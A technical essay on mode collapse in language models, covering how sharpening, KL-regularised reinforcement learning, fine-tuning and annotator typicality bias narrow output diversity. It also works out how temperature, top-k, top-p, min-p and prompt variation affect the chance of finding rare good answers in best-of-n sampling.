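Sharpening keeps the ranking of outputs the same but increases the ratios between their probabilities. With γ = 4, an output that was a tenth as likely as another becomes one ten-thousandth as likely. Sharpening a normal density multiplies its exponent by γ, which divides the variance by γ and leaves the mean unchanged.

Sharpening is reweighting with the output's own log-probability as the reward and β = 1/(γ−1), because π^γ = π · exp((γ−1) ln π). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this log-probability a self-reward.

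### What happens to the best of 10,000

Sharpening a normal density with γ = 4 halves its standard deviation. The table compares this with reweighting that raises the mean by two standard deviations, and with both changes combined. Scores are measured from the original mean, in units of the original standard deviation.

| Distribution | Average best of 10,000 | Chance of a score above 4 | Chance of a score above 5 |
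|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.85 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Mean up by 2 | 5.85 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 740 |
| Spread halved | 1.93 | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10²³ |
| Mean up by 2, spread halved | 3.93 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in a billion |

With half the spread and the same mean, the best of 10,000 draws is only about as high as the best of 23 was before. If the mean also rises by two of the original standard deviations, the best of 10,000 is about as high as the best of 13,500 was before. The narrower model's best draw is then higher than the original's at 100 draws (3.25 against 2.51), equal at about 18,000, and lower at a million (4.43 against 4.86).

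Moderate reweighting moves the whole curve, including its tail, without narrowing it. This result fails when the reweighting is so extreme that no outputs have scores in the new range. If β is a tenth of σ, the formula puts the new mean ten standard deviations above the old one. But among a billion equally likely outputs with normally distributed scores, the best is only about six standard deviations above the mean. The probability then concentrates on the few best outputs, so the spread collapses and the model repeats its highest-reward answers.

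### Varied wording, narrow scores

The sharpening row of the table assumes that outputs with average scores are individually the most likely. But sharpening acts on the probabilities of texts, and likely texts need not have average scores. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies tasks with right and wrong answers, and defines δ as the average log-probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. The share of right answers, P, changes with γ at the rate P(1−P)·δ. Sharpening therefore raises accuracy when right answers are likelier on average than wrong ones, and lowers it when they are less likely. If δ is zero, a little more sharpening makes the texts less varied without changing accuracy.

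Even without any sharpening, samples can also vary a lot in wording but little in score, or the reverse. A proof checker gives a thousand rewordings of one failed proof a score of zero, while of two programs that differ in a single character, one may pass every test and the other none.

Sharpening also penalises ideas that have many wordings. Suppose a model compares time to a river 60% of the time, in ten equally likely wordings, and to a thief 40% of the time, always in the same words. Each river text has probability 0.06, so the thief text is the most likely single output. Sharpening with γ = 4 raises its probability to 99.5%. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 instead sharpens each token's distribution separately, so if the first token decides between the two ideas, the probability of the river comparison rises to about 84%.

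### Imitating a few teachers

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, was one of the earlier attempts to trace the loss of variety to particular training steps. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues fine-tuned a series of models in a controlled set-up and measured diversity after each step. They distinguished the variety of next-token predictions from the variety of finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two differently. These two kinds of variety do not always change together, as with the model that ended every story in a wedding party.

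Supervised fine-tuning follows neither formula exactly. It moves the model towards the distribution of its training answers, so the outcome depends on how varied those answers are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two human answers match. On survey questions, the median ratio of model to human was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of four instruction-tuned models. After enough fine-tuning on real people's answers, it was close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, where the paper measured similarity of program structure instead, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

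Imitation can therefore widen a distribution, but it narrows one when the examples are narrow. This is probably why Olmo 3's Think models, trained on two teachers' solutions, lost most of their variety at this stage. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, similarly found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources preserved more of the breadth of a model's outputs.

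The loss can occur without reward-based training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked models to sample from stated distributions, such as a 70/30 choice, and measured the total variation distance between target and result, where 0 is a perfect match. Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, went from 0.20 as a base model to 0.45 after tuning. More training alone did not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of extra tokens of pretraining, scored 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version.

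If the teachers are better than the base model and more uniform, the scores should follow the last row of the earlier table, with a higher mean and a smaller spread. The effect on very rare outputs is less clear. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's and the target's matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence of the target from the model, but very rare outputs barely affect matching probabilities or Vendi scores.

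The training loss also provides only weak guidance here. If an output never appears in the examples, cutting its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion frees at most 0.0001 of probability for other outputs, which lowers the average loss by at most about 0.0001. So the direct pressure to eliminate an output weakens as it gets rarer. How rare it becomes probably depends more on how closely it resembles the examples, because the model applies what it learns from them to similar texts.

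### Annotators' preference for familiar text

Preference data can introduce sharpening even when the training method is pure reweighting. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar, predictable text, and call this typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Their model of the reward is

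r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α measures how much annotators reward text that the base model finds likely. Substituting this into the reweighting formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When answers are in fact equally useful, such as a set of equally good jokes, the second factor is constant and only the sharpening remains. A better reward model wouldn't remove the sharpening, because the bias is in the judgments the model learns to predict. A weaker penalty makes the sharpening stronger, since β is in the denominator.

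To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model was also rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

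This is good evidence that raters prefer more probable text, but some of that preference may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and organisation, and clear writing may also be more predictable, in which case α partly measures quality.

The size of the effect on training is harder to judge. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives γ = 6.7, which would narrow the distribution drastically. But *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total, and γ falls to 1.03. The estimate also depends on the scale of the ratings, which may differ from the reward scale in training. The study therefore supports the claim that typicality bias narrows the distribution, but it does not show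 that this bias causes most of the collapse.

Sharpening also cannot explain why tuning often changed the number a model chose most often in Ansari's tests, since it preserves the ranking of equally useful answers. Something other than typicality bias must have caused that change, perhaps the examples used in fine-tuning. The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling*, a prompt that requests several answers with their probabilities, doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

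### Objectives with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objectives would often produce a narrow model even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. Their argument uses the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the optimum:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

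If both outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their probability ratio depends only on the exponential. For a reward difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common value, the better output becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so with a weak penalty, a small and possibly meaningless difference in score makes the higher-scoring answer nearly certain to be chosen over the other.

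The same happens to differences of opinion. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out the optimum when 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% another. The optimum raises the 4 to 1 odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the odds become about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Their own method splits the penalty into two parts, one for low variety and one for departing from the reference model, so developers can set each independently.

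Exactly equal rewards lead to a different result. In training on mathematics or code, every right answer usually earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential is then the same for all right answers, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. If one correct method was 15 times as likely as another, it remains 15 times as likely, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second way to end up with a single peak, because the objective never raises the rarer method's probability relative to the more common one's. I think "collapse" is a misleading word for it, because the optimum is no more lopsided among right answers than the reference model was, and both methods become more common as the wrong answers lose probability.

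Reweighting can also make a rare output more likely than a common one, if the rare output's reward is higher by more than β times the difference in log-probability. An output that starts 1,000 times rarer needs a reward advantage of more than 6.9β, which is 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.069 at β = 0.01. A weak penalty therefore makes it easier for rare outputs that the reward model clearly ranks first to become common, even though it reduces variety.

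GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction to the reward. Every output above a quality threshold gets the same base reward, plus a bonus of β times the log of how many times rarer it is than a common good output. At the optimum, the bonus exactly cancels the rarity, so all good outputs become equally likely. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the untrained model had favoured. With the corrected reward, many runs gave both answers about equally often.

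The results in more realistic settings are less striking. Ordinary reinforcement learning on real chat requests barely changed Qwen3-1.7B's average number of functionally distinct answers (from 4.01 to 3.96 or 3.88, with standard errors near 0.25). Two versions of the correction gave 4.14 and 4.62. In a drug-design task, the correction raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from about 6,570 to 6,830, but the number of structurally distinct groups did not rise.

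### The target or the training

In most runs of the experiment with 1 and 2, the model completely stopped giving one of the two answers. The formula for the optimum does not explain this. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the untrained model's ratio between the answers, so a model that sometimes answered 2 before training should still sometimes answer 2 afterward.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, start from the same formula but reach the opposite diagnosis. They argue that with pass-or-fail rewards the target is good, because it removes wrong answers and keeps the variety of right ones. They attribute the loss of diversity to how reinforcement learning approaches the target. Training minimises the KL divergence of the model from the target, which penalises the model heavily for producing outputs the target excludes but fairly lightly for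 omitting some of the outputs it includes. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that models tend to omit outputs in this way mainly when they are too inflexible to match the target.

A small calculation suggests how training can narrow the distribution over right answers even in a perfectly flexible model. The model has one adjustable logit per answer and follows the exact gradient of average reward, with no penalty. Each logit then changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose one right answer starts at 30%, another at 10%, and wrong answers at 60%. The first right answer gains faster because it is more common. The ratio of the two right answers' probabilities grows from 3 to about 8 when accuracy reaches 90%, and to about 24 at 99%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)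 likewise attributes this narrowing to maximising average reward itself, a pressure which a KL penalty only opposes.

Among the right answers, this change has the same effect as sharpening with γ of about 2.9, though no formula for the optimum contains such a power. With no penalty, any mixture of right answers is equally good, so the mixture the model ends up with depends on the path of training. Kruszewski and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs, on theorem proving in the formal language Lean. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained with GRPO, a standard method, produced 16 identical proofs. Methods that approached the same target with a more inclusive measure of divergence solved more problems within 256 tries, which supports their view for pass-or-fail rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is stronger for learned reward models, whose scores vary from answer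 to answer.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to sample from a sharpened base model without any training, and reported single-draw accuracy similar to that of a model trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of compute, and that best-of-n with suitable grading reproduces most of the gains. When they fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution much more closely, the gains were inconsistent. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning follows the sharpening formula.

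### Possible in theory, out of reach in practice

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but an output with nonzero probability can still be too rare to sample in practice. A million draws have a 95% chance of including an output only if its probability is at least about three in a million (e^(−12.7)).

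If two outputs are equally likely before training, the worse one falls below that level once its reward is lower by 12.7β:

| β | Reward gap that puts the worse output beyond a million draws |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.127 |
| 0.001 | 0.0127 |

Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. If the two approaches start out equally likely, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 uses coordinates 1.7% of the time, and about 180 draws give a 95% chance of at least one solution that uses them. At β = 0.01 the probability of using coordinates falls to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and no practical number of draws would be enough.

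Real models have gaps of this size. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gave GPT-4o prompts that explicitly asked for a mixture of answers drawn from a stated distribution. The difference in log-probability between the model's first and second choices ranged from 3.75 to over 16. A 95% chance of drawing the second choice at least once requires about 130 draws at a gap of 3.75 and about 27 million at a gap of 16.

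How much such a loss matters for best-of-n depends on how closely the user's scorer agrees with the training reward. If they agree, the selector would have rejected the lost outputs anyway. But if annotators preferred familiar proofs and the user scores with a proof checker, training may have suppressed an unfamiliar proof that would have passed. An idea may also survive even when each of its wordings is very rare. If it has a thousand wordings, each with a probability of one in a billion, the chance of drawing the idea is one in a million per sample.

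Some sampling methods reduce the probability of some tokens to exactly zero. At each step, nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability, which Kruszewski and colleagues set to 99%. If an unusual proof contains a token outside that set, no number of draws will produce it.

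## What raising the temperature recovers

If a model gives one answer a log-probability 16 higher than another's, a user needs about 27 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing the second. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the gap to 8, which reduces the number of draws to about 9,000. This calculation assumes the two answers are the only candidates, but a real vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point.

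Suppose 100,000 nonsensical tokens each have a log-probability 20 below that of the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is 0.02%. At a temperature of 2, it is 82%, because each token's gap halves to 10 and there are so many of them.

### Errors add up over a long answer

Users normally raise the temperature for the whole answer, so every token carries this risk. The table extends the example to a 200-token answer in which a rare good approach depends on one token, 16 below the favourite, and a single nonsensical token anywhere ruins the answer.

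| Temperature | Answers without nonsense | Odds of the rare choice | Draws for a 95% chance of a clean answer with the rare choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 1 in 8.9 million | 28 million |
| 1.1 | 78% | 1 in 2.1 million | 8 million |
| 1.2 | 32% | 1 in 620,000 | 5.9 million |
| 1.3 | 1.6% | 1 in 220,000 | 41 million |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 makes the rare choice 14 times as common and cuts the share of clean answers to a third of what it was, so the search needs about a fifth as many draws. At 1.3 the rare choice is even more common, but so few answers are clean that the search needs more draws than at 1.

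Raising the temperature token by token also differs from flattening the distribution over whole answers. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, compares the two formulas, which for a temperature τ are

token by token: p(y)^(1/τ) / ∏ₜ Zₜ

whole answers: p(y)^(1/τ) / Z

Zₜ is the sum of the next-token probabilities at position t after raising each to the power 1/τ, so it depends on the text so far. Z is a single sum over all possible answers. Above a temperature of 1, Zₜ is large wherever the model has many plausible continuations, so dividing by Zₜ lowers the probability of texts that pass through such points.

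A two-token example shows how much this can matter. A model asked for a story starts one with probability 0.99, then picks its second token uniformly at random from 1,000 words. With probability 0.01 it starts a refusal, which always has the same second token.

| | Refusals | Effective number of outputs (exponential of entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1% | 987 |
| Temperature 2, token by token | 9% | 722 |
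| Temperature 2, whole outputs | 0.3% | about 1,000 |

Raising the temperature at each token, the usual method, makes this model's output less varied. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that a higher temperature increases the entropy of a single choice, but dispute the common belief that it must make a language model's whole outputs more diverse. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the token-by-token method "myopic" because it ignores how each token affects later ones.

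### Valid answers and varied answers

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, study the trade-off between avoiding bad answers and covering the good ones. For a prompt with a set V of valid answers, they define

validity = Σ p(y), summed over the answers in V

diversity = e^H / |V|

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and H is the entropy of the model's distribution after dropping the invalid answers and renormalising. Diversity is therefore the effective number of valid answers divided by the actual number. If a model asked for a US state names only Texas and Ohio, equally often, its validity is 1 and its diversity is 2/50, or 0.04. The definition treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which is more appropriate for naming a random state than for writing a proof.

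They attribute low diversity to two faults in the next-token probabilities. A distribution is order-calibrated if every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that continue from it. In practice, a few tokens have most of the probability, and valid and invalid tokens are mixed together in a long tail.

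To test which tokens are valid in a story, the researchers forced Qwen3.5-35B to use a given token, let it finish the text with its most likely continuation, and had a judge model grade the result. After the opening word "In", the token ranked 35,007th was "Darth", which led to a good story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle. The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." Any rank cutoff between these two tokens would keep the bad one and exclude the good one.

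The labels are approximate, since the judge agreed with human annotators on about 81% of 100 texts. Sampling the continuations instead of using the most likely one barely changed the results. The mixing got worse from the first token tested to the third, and larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better than smaller ones. The full set of experiments covers 14 models but does not establish whether pretraining or post-training causes the faults.

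### Cutting off the tail

Most sampling software lets users drop unlikely tokens, which should make a high temperature safer. Three rules are common:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction p of the favourite's.

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, top-k with k = 2 keeps two of them, top-p at 0.9 keeps three, and min-p at 0.1 keeps all four.

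Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit on all rules of this kind, including ones that choose a new cutoff at every token. They define precision as the chance of a valid answer when a program picks evenly among the tokens it keeps, and recall as the share of valid answers that remain reachable. Both are products of one factor per position. The theorem assumes that m positions are hard, meaning that whenever the precision factor there is at least e^(−η), the recall factor is at most e^(−ρ). If precision over the whole answer is at least 1 − δ, then

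recall ≤ exp( −ρ · (m − ln(1/(1−δ))/η) )

whenever the inner bracket is positive. High overall precision leaves room for only a few loose cutoffs, and every other hard position loses part of the valid set. For example, suppose that keeping 95% precision at a hard position means losing at least 20% of the valid continuations. With 50 such positions and an overall precision of 80%, at most one valid answer in 27,000 remains reachable.

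This matters less for best-of-n than it may seem. If each of the 50 positions has ten valid choices, keeping one answer in 27,000 still leaves more than 10⁴⁵ answers, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the best ones are among them. Real samplers also use the model's own probabilities instead of picking evenly, so they can keep a long tail with less loss of validity.

To measure the practical loss, the researchers built an oracle filter that kept only tokens labelled valid, and used it for the first two tokens of each answer. The answers had an average embedding distance of 0.40. Top-k, the best ordinary rule, reached 0.33 after a search for its most diverse settings with at least 80% validity. Min-p reached 0.29, and top-p and plain temperature sampling both reached 0.25. The spreads, of 0.11 to 0.15, are large compared with these differences. The oracle also picked evenly among the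 valid tokens it found, which may explain some of its advantage.

Min-p's low score is relevant to an existing dispute. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced the rule, reported better quality and diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed that paper's data and found that its human evaluation had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total. Of 12 comparisons between min-p and the other methods, five favoured min-p at the usual significance level, but only one did after correction for multiple tests.

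They also ran GSM8K with nine model families and sizes, in base and tuned versions, at 31 temperatures. When every rule got the same amount of tuning, min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others, although it scored higher for 2 of 12 models in a rerun with a different prompt format. In a second human study by min-p's developers, min-p beat the other methods at high temperatures, but all the methods scored worse there than at lower temperatures. The evidence for a general advantage is therefore weak. Neither the ratings nor the GSM8K scores measure coverage over many draws, so min-p could still help in a long search.

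### A perfect ranking is not enough

The second theorem in *Sampling More, Getting Less* removes the ranking problem by assuming that valid tokens always come first. It also assumes that all valid answers have the same length, that the number of valid next tokens depends only on the position, and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Let m be the number of positions with at least two valid tokens. Then

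if validity ≥ 1 − ε, diversity ≤ e^(−m·c(ε))

where c(ε) is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. Under very strict validity, each such position at least halves the diversity.

The proof depends on how steeply probability falls with rank. If ten digits are valid and each rank is q times as likely as the one before, invalid tokens have a total probability of q¹⁰. Keeping that below 10% requires q to be at most 0.79, so the tenth digit is at most 13% as likely as the first, and the effective number of digits is at most 8.2 out of ten. The loss is small for one digit, but over 50 digits diversity falls to at most 1/16,000 of its maximum. A higher temperature makes the probabilities fall less steeply but also makes invalid tokens more likely.

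The researchers tested this by asking Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for two, three or four random digits and computing the probability of every possible sequence. The trade-off was worse for longer sequences, and worse still when the digits had to satisfy a condition on their sum. A few sequences were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest, and at higher temperatures invalid outputs gained probability faster than the rare valid ones.

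When generating random US states, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the valid tokens first. A cutoff based only on the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full validity and full diversity. The ordinary rules failed because they did not place the cutoff at the last valid token. For digits with a sum condition, the cutoff based on the number of valid tokens also fell short of this result, so the ranking was also part of the problem.

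### When a higher temperature fails to widen coverage

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, ask how much of a target distribution P, such as human text, a model Q covers. Their measure of recall is

β_λ = Σ min( P(x), Q(x)/λ )

With λ = 0.01, a text counts in full if the model produces it at least a hundredth as often as the target does. They prove that at temperature t

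β_λ ≤ (1/λ) · (number of acceptable texts / Vᴸ) · e^(ZL/t)

where V is the vocabulary size here, L the length of the text and Z the largest gap between two logits. As t rises, the last factor approaches 1 and the bound approaches 1/λ times the share of random token strings that are acceptable. For texts of any length that share is so small that the bound is practically zero even with λ = 0.01.

The bound shows that very high temperatures must fail, but not the temperature at which failure starts. By one estimate, about 0.03% of the vocabulary accounts for 90% of the next-token probability on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. If 0.03% of the vocabulary is acceptable and the largest logit gap is 30, the bound tightens with length only at temperatures above 3.7.

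In their simplified model, recall can rise at lower temperatures before it falls, because the language model makes two errors. At one position it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and at another it gives unacceptable tokens a little too much. Raising the temperature corrects the first error and worsens the second. Recall rose before falling for a small model trained on multiplication problems. For stories and CodeContests, it improved little or not at all before it declined.

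For code, however, Verine and colleagues define recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, which differs from coverage. A model with a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@100 of 40% has a recall of 30 points, while a model with 30% and 50% has a recall of 20 points, even though it solves more problems.

The distinction changes the assessment of their proposed remedy, which is to train for recall and then lower the temperature if necessary. On MathQA-Python, one such method raised the recall of the small model Olmo-1B from 36.6 to 46.1 but lowered its pass@1 from 42.0 to 30.1. Coverage at 100 draws, which is the sum of recall and pass@1, fell from 78.6% to 76.2%. For a larger model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the same method raised coverage from 47.8% to 51.6%. In story writing, another version of the training raised Olmo-1B's recall from 8.9 to 12.6 with almost no loss of precision.

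### The best temperature for a given number of draws

Coding benchmarks have long shown that the best temperature rises with the number of draws. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) cites OpenAI's early Codex study, where the best temperature was about 0.2 for one draw and 0.8 for 100. *CarBoN* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that sampling many times at a low temperature wastes draws on near-identical answers.

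This explanation fails for a single problem with a perfect scorer. A higher success rate per draw raises coverage for every n, so the temperature with the highest success rate is best at every n. The best temperature can change with n only when a benchmark mixes problems that respond differently to temperature, as Slocum and colleagues had also noted.

Jeong gives an example in which half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30t at temperature t, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.25 + 0.15t. The best temperature is 0 for one or two draws, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten, and it approaches 0.78 as the number of draws grows. More draws soon solve the easy problems at any temperature, so the result depends increasingly on the hard ones. With a different mix of problems, the best temperature falls as the number of draws grows. So for someone searching for one proof, having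 more draws is not in itself a reason to raise the temperature.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 answers per problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one answer at zero. Across four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, the pooled answers solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than the 1,024 answers at 0.6. But the pool contains 12 times as many answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra draws.

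In one comparison with a larger budget at a single temperature, Qwen3-4B solved no more of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition with 13,312 draws than with 1,024, once GPT-5 had checked the reasoning and rejected lucky guesses. Pooling draws from different temperatures solved two more. The check was necessary because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 13,312 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the same objection to using coverage at large n to measure reasoning.

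Wu and colleagues conclude that some problems are solvable only at particular temperatures. Their example is a problem with two correct solutions in 1,024 draws at 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the two temperatures were equally good, two successes would both come from the same temperature half the time, so this example is no evidence of a difference.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested this more carefully in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They used four models on code, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. For nearly every problem, the success rate had a single peak, either at zero or at a positive temperature, and then declined.

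They then calculated the best way to divide a budget among temperatures. This split beat every fixed temperature by about 10% at some number of draws, but tuning a single temperature to the budget removed most of this advantage. The even split that Wu and colleagues used did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature.

A simple case shows why mixing temperatures gains so little. Suppose two equally hard problems have different best temperatures, and a compromise temperature works for both. Splitting the draws between the two best temperatures gives each problem only half the draws at its own best. When successes are rare, splitting therefore beats the compromise only if the compromise's success rate is less than half the best rate. For most problems of similar difficulty, it is more than half.

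These results cover problems that the models solve at least occasionally. If 1,500 draws contain no success, the success rate could be as high as 0.2% or as low as one in a billion, or lower. Nobody has measured which temperature is best for outputs that rare.

### With and without a reliable scorer

A proof checker rejects every invalid answer, so generating one wastes only compute. In the 200-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 reduces the share of clean answers by a factor of 3. The higher temperature therefore helps if the rare choice becomes more than 3 times as common, and it becomes 14 times as common.

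The break-even point is much higher if the scorer makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every clean answer that contains the rare choice, rejects all other clean answers, and accepts one invalid answer in a million. The user returns one accepted answer at random. The table gives the chance that this answer is good.

| Draws | Perfect scorer, temperature 1 | Perfect scorer, temperature 1.2 | Fallible scorer, temperature 1 | Fallible scorer, temperature 1.2 |
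|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 million | 66% | 99% | 56% | 43% |
| 100 million | 100% | 100% | 73% | 43% |

Even with the fallible scorer, the higher temperature helps at a million draws, because the main difficulty is finding a good answer at all. It hurts at 10 million, because by then the scorer has usually accepted something, and the result depends on the ratio of good to invalid answers among those it accepts. The higher temperature makes good answers 4.7 times as common but invalid ones 17 times as common. To break even at large n, it would have to make the rare choice about 51 times as common, rather than 3 times.

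The scorer's error rate cancels out of this large-n comparison if it is the same at both temperatures, but it may differ. Nonsense is often easy to reject, which would favour the higher temperature, though a learned reward model may also misjudge text unlike anything in its training data.

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, propose raising the temperature while steering away from answers that are likely to fail. At each step, their formula makes a token's probability proportional to

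(p · e^(ηV))^(1/T)

where p is the model's probability for the token, T is the temperature, V estimates the value of continuing from that token, including the chance of passing the final check, and η sets how much this estimate counts. A practical version, which intervenes only where the model is uncertain, had the best coverage in 16 of 18 comparisons on two programming benchmarks.

Raising the temperature only at selected tokens could greatly reduce the number of draws needed. In the 200-token example, a temperature of 2 at the decisive token and 1 everywhere else would cut the search from 5.9 million draws to about 52,000. But the model puts almost all its probability on one option at that token, so a method that raises the temperature only where the probability is more spread out would not raise it there.

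## What varying the prompt recovers

Raising the temperature at one decisive token would greatly reduce the number of draws needed, but a user seldom knows which token that is. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect, because it changes the probabilities at that token. The temperature stays at 1 throughout, so the rest of the answer stays coherent. Suppose a model makes a rare choice once in 8.9 million draws under the usual prompt, but one alternative prompt in a hundred raises its probability to 50%. A user who picks one of these alternatives at random for each draw gets the rare choice 0.5% of the time, and needs about 600 draws instead of 27 million for a 95% chance of seeing it.

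Even trivial changes to a prompt can shift a model's choices. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models asked to pick at random from "left, right, up, down, fire" preferred "up", but tended to pick "left" and "right" when the list began with "up, down". Some parts of the prompt are harder to vary. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, finds that the role markers and special tokens around each chat message narrow a model's outputs even at high temperature. Rewording the request doesn't change these markers and tokens.

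### A new prompt for every draw

A set of prompts defines a mixture of distributions. If a draw succeeds with probability p, which differs between prompts, the coverage of n draws depends on how the user spreads them:

one random prompt for all n draws: average of [1 − (1−p)ⁿ]

a new random prompt for each draw: 1 − (1 − average p)ⁿ

The chance that all n draws fail is never lower with one randomly chosen prompt than with a new random prompt for each draw. If p is a prompt's success probability, this chance is the average of (1−p)ⁿ over prompts in the first case and (1 − average p)ⁿ in the second. The first is at least as large because (1−p)ⁿ is a convex function of p. With one prompt, a low p affects all n draws, while choosing a new prompt each time makes the draws independent.

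Suppose half of the prompts give a 1% chance of success per draw and the other half give none.

| Draws | One random prompt | New prompt for each draw | A prompt known to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 32% | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

With ten draws, varying the prompt hardly changes the chance of success. After 1,000 draws from a single prompt, more draws would add almost nothing, and the 50% success rate is the chance that the prompt was one of the good ones. The correlation between two draws from the same random prompt is only about 0.005 here, but over 1,000 draws that is enough to halve the chance of success compared with varying the prompt.

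Someone with one habitual prompt usually can't tell whether it suits the problem at hand, so their choice is effectively random, even though most users don't pick their prompt at random.

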